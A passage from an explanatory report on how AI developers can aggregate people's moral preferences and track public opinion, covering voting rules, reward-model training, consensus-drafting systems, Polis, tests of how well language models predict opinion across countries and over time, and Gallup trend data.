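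*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extended this result. Few voting rules meet the paper's tests for picking the options that dominate the others when voters can hold any rankings, but many do when the rankings come from models of this kind, and those rules all select the same option. Fioravanti and colleagues think this helps designers, who can justify a car's decision by citing the good properties of all these rules.

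The voting rules agree in the driverless-car system because its third step averages the voters' weights. This replaces a divided public with one imaginary, slightly inconsistent voter, and so determines the winner before any vote takes place. No single model of this kind could have produced the votes of the 100 people above. If B were the best reply in such a model, the ranking B, A, C would be at least as common as A, B, C, but nobody holds the first and 40 people hold the second. A and C fail similar tests.

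#### How accurate the system is

The team tested the third step by comparing the summary's choice with the winner of a Borda count among rankings sampled from the individual models. In 3,000 test cases, the two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This test did not measure whether each individual's model was accurate. In simulations with 20 features, models picked the correct winner 74.6% of the time after learning from 30 comparisons per voter and 88.2% after learning from 100. The website's visitors made only about 14 choices each to fit models with 23 weights.

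Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across voters. They also point to a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen people who worked with the charity answered comparisons, many of them up to 100 each, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. A small group of well-informed people may therefore yield better models than a million casual visitors, although the group would not be representative of society.

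### What averaging does to a minority

Averaging sounds as though it should give a group influence in proportion to its size. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that it gives a minority less than that. They consider a population of two groups, in which everybody in a group has the same weights. The minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population. A set of weights is like an arrow, and only its direction affects which outcome a car chooses. The averaged arrow points in the direction of

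$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_D$$

where $\theta_A$ is the majority's arrow and $\theta_D$ the minority's, both of the same length. The larger the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. Feffer and colleagues then look only at the cases in dispute, and the share that the minority wins is

$$\frac{\text{angle between the averaged arrow and } \theta_A}{\text{angle between } \theta_D \text{ and } \theta_A}$$

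The table applies this formula to a minority of one third, the size of the smaller group in the two-group society used earlier.

| Angle between the groups | Cases on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 32% |
| 90° | 50% | 30% |
| 120° | 67% | 25% |
| 150° | 83% | 16% |

A minority with nearly the same views as the majority gets close to its fair share of one third, but a minority with very different views, which has the most at stake, gets about half of that. Even so, when everyone is honest, averaging treats this minority better than a majority vote on each case would, because the minority would lose every vote.

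The majority can take back even these concessions by exaggerating. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can report weights that bring the average back to its own true view. At 120°, for example, the minority's best tactic is to report an arrow at right angles to the majority's true one, which pulls the average as far as possible. The majority can cancel this by reporting an arrow 30° to the other side of its true view. Once neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. For a one-third minority, this stable point exists only if the groups are less than 150° apart. Otherwise, the two sides would keep adjusting their reports indefinitely.

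The Moral Machine's visitors had no reason to exaggerate their preferences because they were answering a quiz, but people who knew that their answers would control cars or chatbots would have a reason to. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members could do this without conspiring, as long as they knew roughly how large the groups were and which side the average favored. Their model is very simple, though. Real groups are mixed, and people answer comparisons instead of reporting their weights directly.

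Taking the median of each weight instead of the average would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but the larger group would then win every dispute, even if everyone reported honestly. Randomised dictatorship solves both problems by picking one person at random and using that person's preferences for everyone. The minority then prevails in a third of disputes on average, however far apart the groups are. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's answers count only if that person is picked, and then they decide everything.

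Economists have called drawing one person at random and following their judgement unattractive, because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. In a fleet of self-driving cars, drawing a new person for each crash could make identical crashes end differently, while drawing one person for the whole fleet would impose a stranger's morals on everyone. Feffer and colleagues conclude that no mechanism will reconcile values that really conflict, and that people also need ways to debate them.

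### The hidden vote in preference training

Training a reward model amounts to holding a vote, which chatbot developers rarely do directly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard training method ranks outputs by their Borda count. Here an output's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each other output, which gives the same order as the points in the 100-voter example.

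The result follows from what training does. Developers adjust the scores $R$ until the choices that the scores predict are as close as possible to the choices people made, with a small penalty for extreme scores. At the best fit, every output $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{b} \frac{e^{R(a)}}{e^{R(a)} + e^{R(b)}} + c\,R(a) = \sum_{b} p(a, b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$, with $p(a,a) = 1/2$, and $c$ is a small positive number that comes from the penalty. Both sums run over all outputs. The right side is the number of outputs times the Borda count of $a$. The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

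The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs and a reward model that can give any output any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so its rankings tend towards the Borda ranking but may not match it. If developers trained a reward model on every pairwise choice of the 100 voters above, B would score about 0.6 higher than A, and C about 0.2 higher than A. The chatbot would learn to favour B, although no one had decided that the Borda count was the right rule.

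#### What the Borda count leaves out

A reward model trained on people's choices has no information about how much each choice matters to the person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a federal programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

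Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and that each loses 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while each low-income user gains 10. Mentioning the grant then produces an average gain of 1.2 units per user (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but the reward model captures only that 80% of choices went against mentioning it. If users had rated the benefit of each reply numerically, and the developers had fitted the scores to those ratings, the scores would have approached the average benefit. This assumes that people can rate benefits on a common scale, which is hard to do.

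The winner can also change when developers add or remove other outputs. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with five options. Half of the voters rank them *x, u, v, y, w* and the other half rank them *y, w, x, u, v*. Under the Borda count, *x* wins, but *y* wins if *u* and *v* are removed, even though nobody has changed their mind about *x* and *y*. A chatbot's developers choose which replies people compare, usually by sampling them from the model itself, so the sampling can affect which view scores highest.

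Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that people have a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 51 people rank three replies X, Y, Z and 49 rank them Y, X, Z, with two points for first place and one for second. X wins by 151 points to 149. If three of the 49 falsely rank X below Z, X falls to 148 and Y wins. Someone paid to compare chatbot replies could do the same by choosing a bad reply over a good one that rivals their favourite.

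Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to train the reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single score. Replies that some people love and others hate then get a wider range than replies that everybody finds passable. The method detected the conflict in data where some people had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, with no record of which standard applied to each choice. Marking down replies with wide ranges made the reward model much less likely to prefer replies that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Developers still have to decide what the chatbot should do when a wide range shows that people disagree.

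### Consent instead of a single winner

Developers often don't need to pick a single output, because a chatbot can phrase a good answer in many ways. It may matter more to know which answers society would refuse to accept. Dong and colleagues study rules that return the set of options with society's consent, which could include all of them or none. Each person ranks the options and also marks the ones they find acceptable, which is information the 100 voters' rankings lacked. An option can lack consent for three reasons: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

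The simplest rule for the first ground is a threshold, such as approval by half of the voters. The rule for the second ground is the veto described earlier, which lets a cohesive minority block an option.

The rule for the third ground compares options in pairs. A voter who accepts only one of the two counts in favour of that one. A voter who accepts neither counts in favour of the one they rank higher, and a voter who accepts both doesn't count. An option survives if it can reach every other option through a chain of wins or ties. If voters unanimously accept any options, only those survive.

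Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. One contained 319 questions in which people ranked four chatbot replies to an ethical prompt and could flag any reply as unacceptable. Another used the weights that the 301 participants in a kidney allocation survey gave to facts about patients.

| Ground | Rule used alone | What got through in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Too little support | Approval by half of the voters | Options that a minority should have been able to block, on 50 of the 319 chatbot questions and in 37 of the 60 kidney cases |
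| Harm to a minority | Minority veto | Options with less than half of the voters' approval, on 52 of the chatbot questions and in all the kidney cases |
| A clearly better option | Pairwise comparison | Options with less than half of the voters' approval, on 7 of the chatbot questions |

Their preferred rule combines all three. It first measures a minority's size against the number of people who accept the option, not the whole population. In the two-group society, the dissenters in the smaller group could then block the majority's view by ranking seven options out of ten above it, instead of eight. This also guarantees that at least half the voters approve of every surviving option. The pairwise comparison then removes options that are clearly worse than others. The combined rule let through none of the failures in the table.

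It is also very strict. In the kidney cases, it left only one or two patients out of 100 on average. On a question where everyone accepts one reply, it rules out a reply that 99% accept, which seems excessive for a chatbot that could reasonably give either. Some of the tests use approvals that the researchers generated. In the kidney data, they assumed that participants accepted any patient their weights gave a positive value. Dong and colleagues also assume that everyone answers truthfully, and they leave open how easily people could manipulate these rules.

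### Statements written to win agreement

All of these rules choose among options that already exist. A language model can write new ones. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* describes how Michiel Bakker and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a model to do this. They recruited 3,211 people in Britain, in groups of four or five, and gave them questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. The process had four stages:

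1. Each participant wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters read the opinions and drafted 16 statements that the group might accept.
3. A reward model predicted how far each participant would agree with each draft, given the opinion that participant had written.
4. A formula combined the predictions into one score per draft, and participants rated the winning statement from 1 to 7.

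An ordinary reward model pools everyone's choices, so the Borda count is built into its scores. Here the predictions stay separate until the last stage, and developers can change the aggregation rule without retraining anything. The team used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

$$W_\alpha = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s predicted agreement, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the least satisfied people get. The formula gives the average when $\alpha = 0$ and the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the predictions' product, when $\alpha = 1$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest prediction. Suppose four people's predicted agreement is 6, 6, 6 and 1 for one draft, and 5, 5, 4 and 4 for another. The first draft has the higher average, 4.75 to 4.5. The second has the higher geometric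 mean, about 4.5 to 3.8, and the higher minimum, 4 to 1.

In the experiment, the choice did not reliably change a group's average or lowest agreement. The 16 drafts may rarely have differed as much as the two in this example, because one model wrote them all from the same opinions.

Participants preferred the statements to those of models without this training more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. The second comparison was easier because the members had been stating their own views, not trying to win over the others. When the team left a member's opinion out without telling the group, that member was more likely to reject the statement. The statements therefore depended on whose opinions went into them, so one drafted from five people's opinions can't represent a country's.

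One of the published examples shows how a statement can win agreement. Three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. Two broadly wanted to keep the current limits, and the third wanted to lower them to cut pollution and deaths. The model's statement called the current limits appropriate, asked for stricter enforcement near schools, and said people needed more education about the effects of fast driving on pollution. The model adopted the majority's position on the limits and presented the third person's reasons as a topic for education, which none of the three had suggested.

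The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, extends this design. It predicts how each participant would rank the drafts and combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants chose its statements over ones written by human mediators in about 56% of comparisons. They also rated its statements as clearer and less biased, and their own views often moved closer together.

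Beating a human mediator is a harder test than beating an unedited opinion, but a 56% share is a modest lead. Neither result shows that a statement is fair to those who still disagree. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should support public deliberation, but they warn that summaries written by language models often underrepresent minority views. They want language models to help people understand and answer one another without reaching conclusions for them, and to be kept at a distance from formal democratic decisions. The paper argues from other people's research and doesn't measure how often such a system underrepresents minority views.

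### Finding agreement that already exists

Polis, an online platform for public consultation, looks for agreement without writing anything. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The software then groups people who vote alike across all the statements and looks for statements that every group supports. The measure it uses, group-informed consensus, is

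$$\text{GIC}(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{1 + A_g(s)}{2 + N_g(s)}$$

where $N_g(s)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who voted on statement $s$, and $A_g(s)$ is the number who agreed. Each fraction is roughly the share of a group that agrees. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme value, so a group in which two people voted and both agreed counts as 75% in favour. Multiplying the fractions means that one group's opposition can sink a statement, however popular it is elsewhere.

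This measure distinguishes between the two societies that look the same under a single percentage. Suppose the larger group has 200 voters and the smaller has 100.

| Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Overall agreement | GIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 70% | 0.19 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The statement with 60% support in both groups ranks above the divisive one with 70% overall. A group's size has almost no effect on its influence, so a small group that votes alike can keep a statement that nearly everyone else supports from ranking high. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. Support of 80% in every group gives a score of about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so scores can be used to rank statements within one consultation but not to compare consultations.

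Polis and the drafting systems produce different kinds of evidence. A high score on Polis means that people with different outlooks already accept a sentence that one of them wrote, whereas a high rating for a drafted statement means that people accept wording that a model generated to be acceptable to them, sometimes after a process that changed their views. A drafted statement may be more useful to a group that has to act together, and it can reveal compromises nobody had thought of. But it can also get a high rating by leaving out whatever the group disagreed about, as the statement on speed limits nearly did. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish deliberation, in which people revise their views after hearing others' reasons, from adding up the preferences people already have.

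A developer trying to match societal consensus could treat a high Polis score as evidence of what the participants agreed on before any model was involved. A statement drafted by a model would need a further check. The developer could show it to a sample of the public who took no part in the discussion, alongside statements that take a clear side, and see whether these people accept it too.

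## How well do language models reflect public opinion and its changes?

Every aggregation rule needs people's judgements as input, but good surveys are slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to ask a language model what the public thinks, since these models learn from vast amounts of text in which people discuss politics, manners and morals. Whether this works depends on which of two abilities the developer needs.

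A language model can reflect public opinion by predicting it or by matching it by default. Predicting it means that if a developer asks what share of Canadians oppose considering past crimes when allocating kidneys, the model should give a figure close to what a good survey would find. Matching it by default means that when a Canadian user asks a chatbot for its view on the same issue, without mentioning Canada or surveys, the reply should fit what Canadians think. A model could predict opinion well without matching it by default, for example if it correctly estimates that 70% of people hold a view but argues against that view whenever a user raises it.

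Santurkar and colleagues started this line of research in 2023 with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which compared models' answers to survey questions with those of demographic groups in the United States. To get a distribution of answers from a model, researchers can ask it the same question many times and count the answers, read the probability it assigns to each option, or ask it to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025) found that the estimated percentages came closest to human data, and many later studies rely on them. These studies therefore mostly test how well models predict people's answers, even when they describe the results as the models' opinions.

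### Everyday norms in one country and in ninety

Models can be very good at predicting the norms of a country they know well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used Americans' ratings of how appropriate behavior is in 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. There were also 555 participants, each of whom rated 50 scenarios from 0 to 9. The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating of each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any participant's. With its estimates rounded to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, it still beat 553 of them. Three later models, also rounded, beat between 96% and 99% of participants.

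The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average while the people were giving their own ratings. Someone who sees nothing wrong with swearing in a bar counts as inaccurate if most people object, even if that person knows they are in the minority. Strimling and colleagues reply that judging what is appropriate already involves estimating a shared standard. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* provides better evidence. It compared six models' estimates with those of 320 people for the same scenarios, and the models were still more accurate.

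The models also tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while the human rating was 6.4, perhaps because people thought of hymns and scripture. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro underestimated it too. Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. Similar answers from three models are therefore weaker confirmation than similar answers from three independent sources.

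Models are much worse at predicting how norms differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimates and ratings across societies was 0.23 to 0.33, so the models were often wrong about which societies were stricter.

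The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would give the models more text to learn from. Prompting in the local language helped modestly, but not with Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where the survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the measured difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. Most of the survey's respondents were students, but asking GPT-5 about students hardly improved its accuracy.

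Eriksson and colleagues also left the society out of the prompt, which comes closer to testing a model's default. In three of the four models, the resulting ratings were closer to the model's own estimates for the United States than to its estimates for any other society, and in the fourth the United States came second. The ratings matched Americans' actual survey answers less closely. When the 90 societies were ranked by how well their surveyed norms matched the default ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model.

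All these tests use average ratings, which, like the Moral Machine's averages, can't show whether a consensus exists.

### Why compare whole distributions

A test that checks only the most common answer has a similar problem, which gets worse when the aim is to track change. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Bangladesh, where the World Values Survey asked whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country.

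| Answer | 1996 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% |

"Very bad" was the most common answer about army rule in both 1996 and 2018, but the share who called it fairly or very bad fell from 93% to 61%, less than a two-thirds majority. A model that answered "very bad" for both years would get full marks on a test of most common answers, and a developer relying on that test would miss that the consensus had ended.

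To measure the change, Saha and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. For a question with $K$ equally spaced options, their version is

$$W(p, q) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \left|F_p(j) - F_q(j)\right|$$

where $F_p(j)$ is the share of people in distribution $p$ who chose option $j$ or an earlier one. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that everyone moved from one end of the scale to the other. In the Bangladeshi case, the running totals after the first three options are 1.0%, 6.8% and 29.9% in 1996, and 13.1%, 39.0% and 61.2% in 2018. The gaps are 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points, and their average gives a distance of 0.25. On a yes-or-no question, the distance is just the change in the share who say yes.

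The most common answer can also change when opinion has hardly moved. Between 1987 and 1992, Americans' most common view of the conflict between unemployed people and people with jobs went from "not very strong" to "strong", but the distance between the two years' distributions of answers was only 0.024.

Comparing only the most common answer in each year is an unreliable way to detect shifts in opinion. Among the cases in which Saha and colleagues found a shift in the distribution of answers, 68.2% had the same most common answer in both years. Among the cases with little or no shift, 8.5% had a different one.

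### Do models match recent opinion best?

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models on 144 questions that the World Values Survey asked in 66 countries. Their alignment score, taken from Santurkar and colleagues, is one minus the average distance between the model's answers and the respondents', so 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 0.86 across countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did not fit China especially well. It scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt, and its pattern across countries was similar to GPT-4's.

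A model can score well on a country by giving answers that are typical across countries, without any particular knowledge of that country. Liu and colleagues averaged all the countries' answers and scored that average against each country. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.89 for Chile, but the average fitted Chile better.

To see which period the models match, Liu and colleagues used 75 questions from the three latest waves of the survey, which cover roughly 2005 to 2022. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both fitted the latest wave best. They suggest two reasons: the people whose feedback developers use in training hold today's views, and mobile internet and social media have made recent opinions more plentiful in the training data. They didn't test either explanation. Comparing a model before and after training on human feedback could separate the two, but all of the models they used had already been through such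 training.

The result covers few countries. Liu and colleagues kept only those where a model's score was within 0.02 of the world average's score, a limit they set so that at least five countries would remain. If they measured these scores on the latest survey wave, as they did in the rest of the study, they may have favoured countries where the models happened to fit that wave well. A better fit to recent surveys than to old ones also doesn't show that a model can identify how opinion has changed, because a model that always gave the same answer, close to today's opinion, would get the same result.

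### ChronoCulture: the same question in two years

ChronoCulture directly tests how well models track changes in public opinion. Saha and colleagues took 408 questions from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, covering 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. They built 10,360 pairs, each with the full distribution of answers to one question in one country in an older and a newer year. They asked six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, to estimate the percentage of people giving each answer in each year, using prompts that differed only in the date.

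A model may fail on a question because it knows little about the country, not because it can't follow change. Saha and colleagues therefore also asked each question without a date and kept the 75% of pairs in which the undated prediction came closest to the data from at least one year. This left 7,767 pairs for each model, and the results are more favourable to the models than they would be on all the pairs.

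They grouped the pairs by how far opinion had really moved. A distance of up to 0.03 counts as stable, because samples of 500 people can differ by that much by chance. The table gives the range across the six models. The last two columns leave out pairs where a model made identical predictions for both years.

| Real change in opinion | Both predictions within 0.10 of the data | Identical predictions for both years | Median share of the change captured | Median agreement on direction |
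|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (up to 0.03) | 54–80% | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |
| Moderate (0.03 to 0.10) | 44–66% | 16–56% | 60–95% | 0.21–0.50 |
| Strong (0.10 to 0.20) | 23–37% | 12–46% | 38–50% | 0.71–0.88 |
| Very strong (0.20 or more) | 10–20% | 10–33% | 26–40% | 0.84–0.92 |

#### Size and direction

The models captured a smaller share of the change when opinion had moved more. If support on a yes-or-no question rose by 30 points, a model that captured 26% to 40% of the change would predict a rise of about 8 to 12 points. Including the identical predictions lowers the share captured to at most 46% in any group.

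Models were better at predicting the direction of change. Saha and colleagues measured this by subtracting the older year's running totals from the newer year's, which gives 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 for the Bangladeshi example. They did the same for the model's predictions and scored how closely the two lists matched in direction, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). Agreement was weak for moderate changes and strong for the largest ones.

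Models also predicted change where there was none. In 30% to 36% of the stable pairs, the two predictions were more than 0.03 apart.

#### Two predictions, one year

Where opinion had shifted at least moderately between two years, a model's predictions for the two years were both closer to the same year's data in 80% to 87% of cases. That year was the older one about as often as the newer one. Each prediction was closer to its own year's data in only 9% to 15% of cases.

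This is weaker evidence than it looks that models are insensitive to time. Suppose support for a policy rose from 40% to 60%, and a model predicts 56% for the older year and 62% for the newer one. Both predictions are closer to 60%, so this case counts against the model, although it got the direction right and predicted 6 points of the 20-point rise. When the real shift is small, an ordinary error in the overall level of support is enough to put both predictions closer to the same year's result. But even among the very strong shifts, both predictions were closer to the same year's result in 67% to 79% of cases.

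#### Naming the year

When the prompt had no date, the models' predictions were closest to the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases. For questions with data from exactly two years, Saha and colleagues found that the undated predictions of one model, Llama 3.3, were closer to the newer data 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Adding the year to the prompt made predictions better about as often as it made them worse, and on average changed almost nothing. The exception was very strong shifts, where naming the older year reduced the distance by 0.03 to 0.05 but naming the newer year didn't help. Saha and colleagues also tested using each model's undated prediction for both years. This was more accurate than the dated predictions for stable and moderate pairs, but it fails completely on very strong shifts because no single distribution can be within 0.10 of two that are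 more than 0.20 apart.

#### Topics and regions

Models were worst at tracking change in political and economic opinion. On World Values Survey questions about democracy, they got both years right in 71% of stable pairs, but in only 17% of pairs with strong or very strong shifts. On family questions in the other survey, they got both years right in 40% of pairs with large shifts, although opinion on family had moved further.

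Regions differed in a similar way. In the World Values Survey, models got 71% to 73% of pairs right on stable questions in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. On questions where opinion had shifted a lot, they got 35% right for Western countries and 16% for the Middle East and North Africa. The regional gap was smaller in the second survey. A developer who tested a model only on stable questions would miss these differences.

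### Forty countries on a cultural map

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, using different methods and models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They combined ten World Values Survey measures to place countries on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on economic and physical security to a focus on tolerance, participation and quality of life. They compared how 40 countries had moved on the map since about 1999 with how four models placed them.

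When the prompt named only the country, the models placed that country 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. This is fairly accurate, since the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. Without a country in the prompt, the distance was 0.49 to 0.62, which shows how much a model's default answers can differ from its predictions about a particular society.

Daryani and colleagues found the survey that best matched each of the models' placements, and on average it was 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the country's latest one. Part of this lag comes from the method. A placement can't match a survey later than the latest one, so any error can only make a model look more out of date. The four models were 0.67 to 0.97 survey waves behind, compared with 1 to 1.5 for a model that matched surveys at random, so they lean towards recent data, but not strongly.

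This helps to reconcile ChronoCulture with Liu and colleagues' result. Averaged over all the countries that had moved, Daryani and colleagues' models also fitted the latest wave best, but that wave was the best match for between 36% and about 57% of the individual countries. Models can therefore fit recent data modestly better on average even when older data is the best match for many countries.

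For movement over time, the results were mixed:

- Between 83% and 92% of countries moved in broadly the right direction, meaning within 90 degrees of their real path.
- In the ten countries with a clear, steady path, the models captured a median of 45% to 68% of the distance.
- Naming the year of the latest survey brought the models no closer to it.

Nearly every country moved towards secular and tolerant values, so a model that assumed this of all of them would get the direction right most of the time. To check whether the models had more specific information, Daryani and colleagues shuffled each model's steps between periods, for example comparing its step for 2005–2012 with the country's actual change in 2012–2017. If a model has information about when a country changed, shuffling should make the match worse. Only Gemini 3.6 Flash passed this test in every version of the analysis.

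Public opinion reversed direction in six countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe. Models reproduced both the reversal and at least half of the movement around it in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model. For Zimbabwe, Claude reproduced the reversal at the right time but only 19% of the actual movement.

A model that has mostly learned a general trend in public opinion will keep predicting that trend even when a society's opinion reverses, so a system that relied on its predictions would no longer match that society's consensus.

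The two studies differ on how well models capture the direction of opinion change. Daryani and colleagues found broad agreement in most countries, while Saha and colleagues found weak agreement unless the shift was large. Combining ten measures into one position lets errors on single questions cancel out, which probably explains some of the difference, but the studies also used different models. ChronoCulture's test is more relevant to a developer who needs to know about one question, such as assisted dying.

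### What a developer can learn by asking a model

When a model has good information about a country and opinion on a question is stable, it can give a reasonable first estimate of the distribution of opinion. That estimate is usually not precise enough to establish a consensus. ChronoCulture counts a prediction as accurate if it is within 0.10 of the data, so on a yes-or-no question, an estimate of 70% counts as accurate when the true figure is 60%. A developer checking for a two-thirds supermajority could get the wrong answer from that estimate.

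The developer also has to know that opinion is stable, and the model is a poor guide to that. Identical predictions for 2010 and 2020 are weak evidence that nothing changed, because models also gave identical predictions for 10% to 33% of the very strong shifts. A predicted change is not much better evidence that opinion moved, because models often predicted changes for stable questions. At most, a developer can reasonably use a predicted change to infer the direction of a large shift that other evidence has already established.

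Using language models to judge agreement between societies is particularly risky because they make societies look more alike than they are. A developer who asks a model whether a practice is acceptable in both Germany and Turkey may find a consensus that doesn't exist. Models might also understate differences between groups within a country, which matters for anyone who requires agreement across groups. ChronoCulture can't show whether they do, because it treats each country as a single population.

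A developer can't tell from any of these predictions how a chatbot will reply to ordinary users. The developer would have to test that separately by collecting replies to everyday questions and comparing them with public opinion where people use the system. If the developer named the country in the test but not in the product, the result would be misleadingly good.

Survey data can improve a model's predictions. Liu and colleagues gave models a country's real answers to five questions before asking about others, and the average alignment score for China rose from 0.81 to 0.86. Using Chinese throughout raised it to 0.88. A model may therefore be more useful for predicting answers to questions that a recent survey left out than for replacing the survey, although the survey's errors would carry over into the predictions.

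The newest opinions are the hardest to check. ChronoCulture's data end in 2022, and the next wave of the World Values Survey had not come out when Saha and colleagues wrote. If a model's output suggests that a country's opinion has changed since then, developers have no later wave to compare it with, and models' record on earlier shifts gives little reason to accept the claim unchecked.

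## How can a system be kept up to date as opinion moves?

Language models are poor at detecting shifts in opinion, so a developer who wants a system to continue to match societal consensus has to keep surveying people and update the system when their answers change. How often they need to do this depends on opinion drift, the change in a population's distribution of opinions over time.

### Fast, flat and reversing opinions

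The polling company Gallup has asked Americans some of the same moral questions for decades. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that approval of marriage between Black and White people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. The rise was uneven. Approval was only 20% in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court legalised interracial marriage nationwide, and it jumped from 48% to 64% between two consecutive polls in the 1990s.

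| Opinion among US adults | Early reading | Latest reading | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of marriage between Black and White people | 4% (1958) | 94% (2021) | +1.4 points |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | 27% (1996) | 65% (2026) | +1.3 points |
| Abortion should be legal only under certain circumstances | 54% (1975) | 48% (2026) | −0.1 points |
| Affairs between married people are morally acceptable | 7% (2001) | 7% (2026) | 0 |

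The abortion figures and the latest figure for affairs come from Gallup (2026). An AI system that matched American opinion on affairs in 2001 would still match it now, but one that matched opinion on same-sex marriage in 1996 would be badly out of date.

U.S. support for same-sex marriage reached 71% in 2022 and 2023 and then fell to 65% by May 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Most of the fall was among Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37%.

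A stable average can also hide changes within groups. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 60% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 38% wanted it to be illegal, the same shares as in 1995. But the gap between the two parties' supporters has grown from 24 points in 2007 to at least 48. A developer who tracked only the national figure would see no reason to update a system, but one who required agreement across groups would notice the widening gap.

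### New generations or changed minds?

Opinion can drift because older people die and younger people with different views grow up, or because people change their minds. Generational replacement is slow, and a developer can partly foresee it by polling today's 18-year-olds. Changes of mind can happen quickly and can reverse.

Gallup's figures on interracial marriage by age allow a rough separation of the two.

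| Age at the time of the survey | Approval in 1991 | Approval in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 64% | 98% |
| 30 to 49 | 56% | 97% |
| 50 and over | 27% | 91% |

Everybody aged 50 or over in 2021 was at least 20 in 1991, when approval was no higher than 64% in any age group. If nobody had changed their mind, approval among the over-50s would have been at most about 64% in 2021. It was 91%, so at least 27 points of the rise in this age group came from people changing their minds, apart from small effects of immigration and differences in life expectancy.

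Generational replacement alone would usually be too slow to explain changes this large. Suppose 1.5% of a country's adults die each year and the same number turn 18. If 40% of those who die supported a policy and 80% of the newcomers do, replacement raises support by 0.6 points a year (1.5% of the 40-point gap). American support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.7 points a year between 1996 and 2022. Support among Republicans has since fallen 18 points, an even faster change, although some of the fall could be due to supporters leaving the party.

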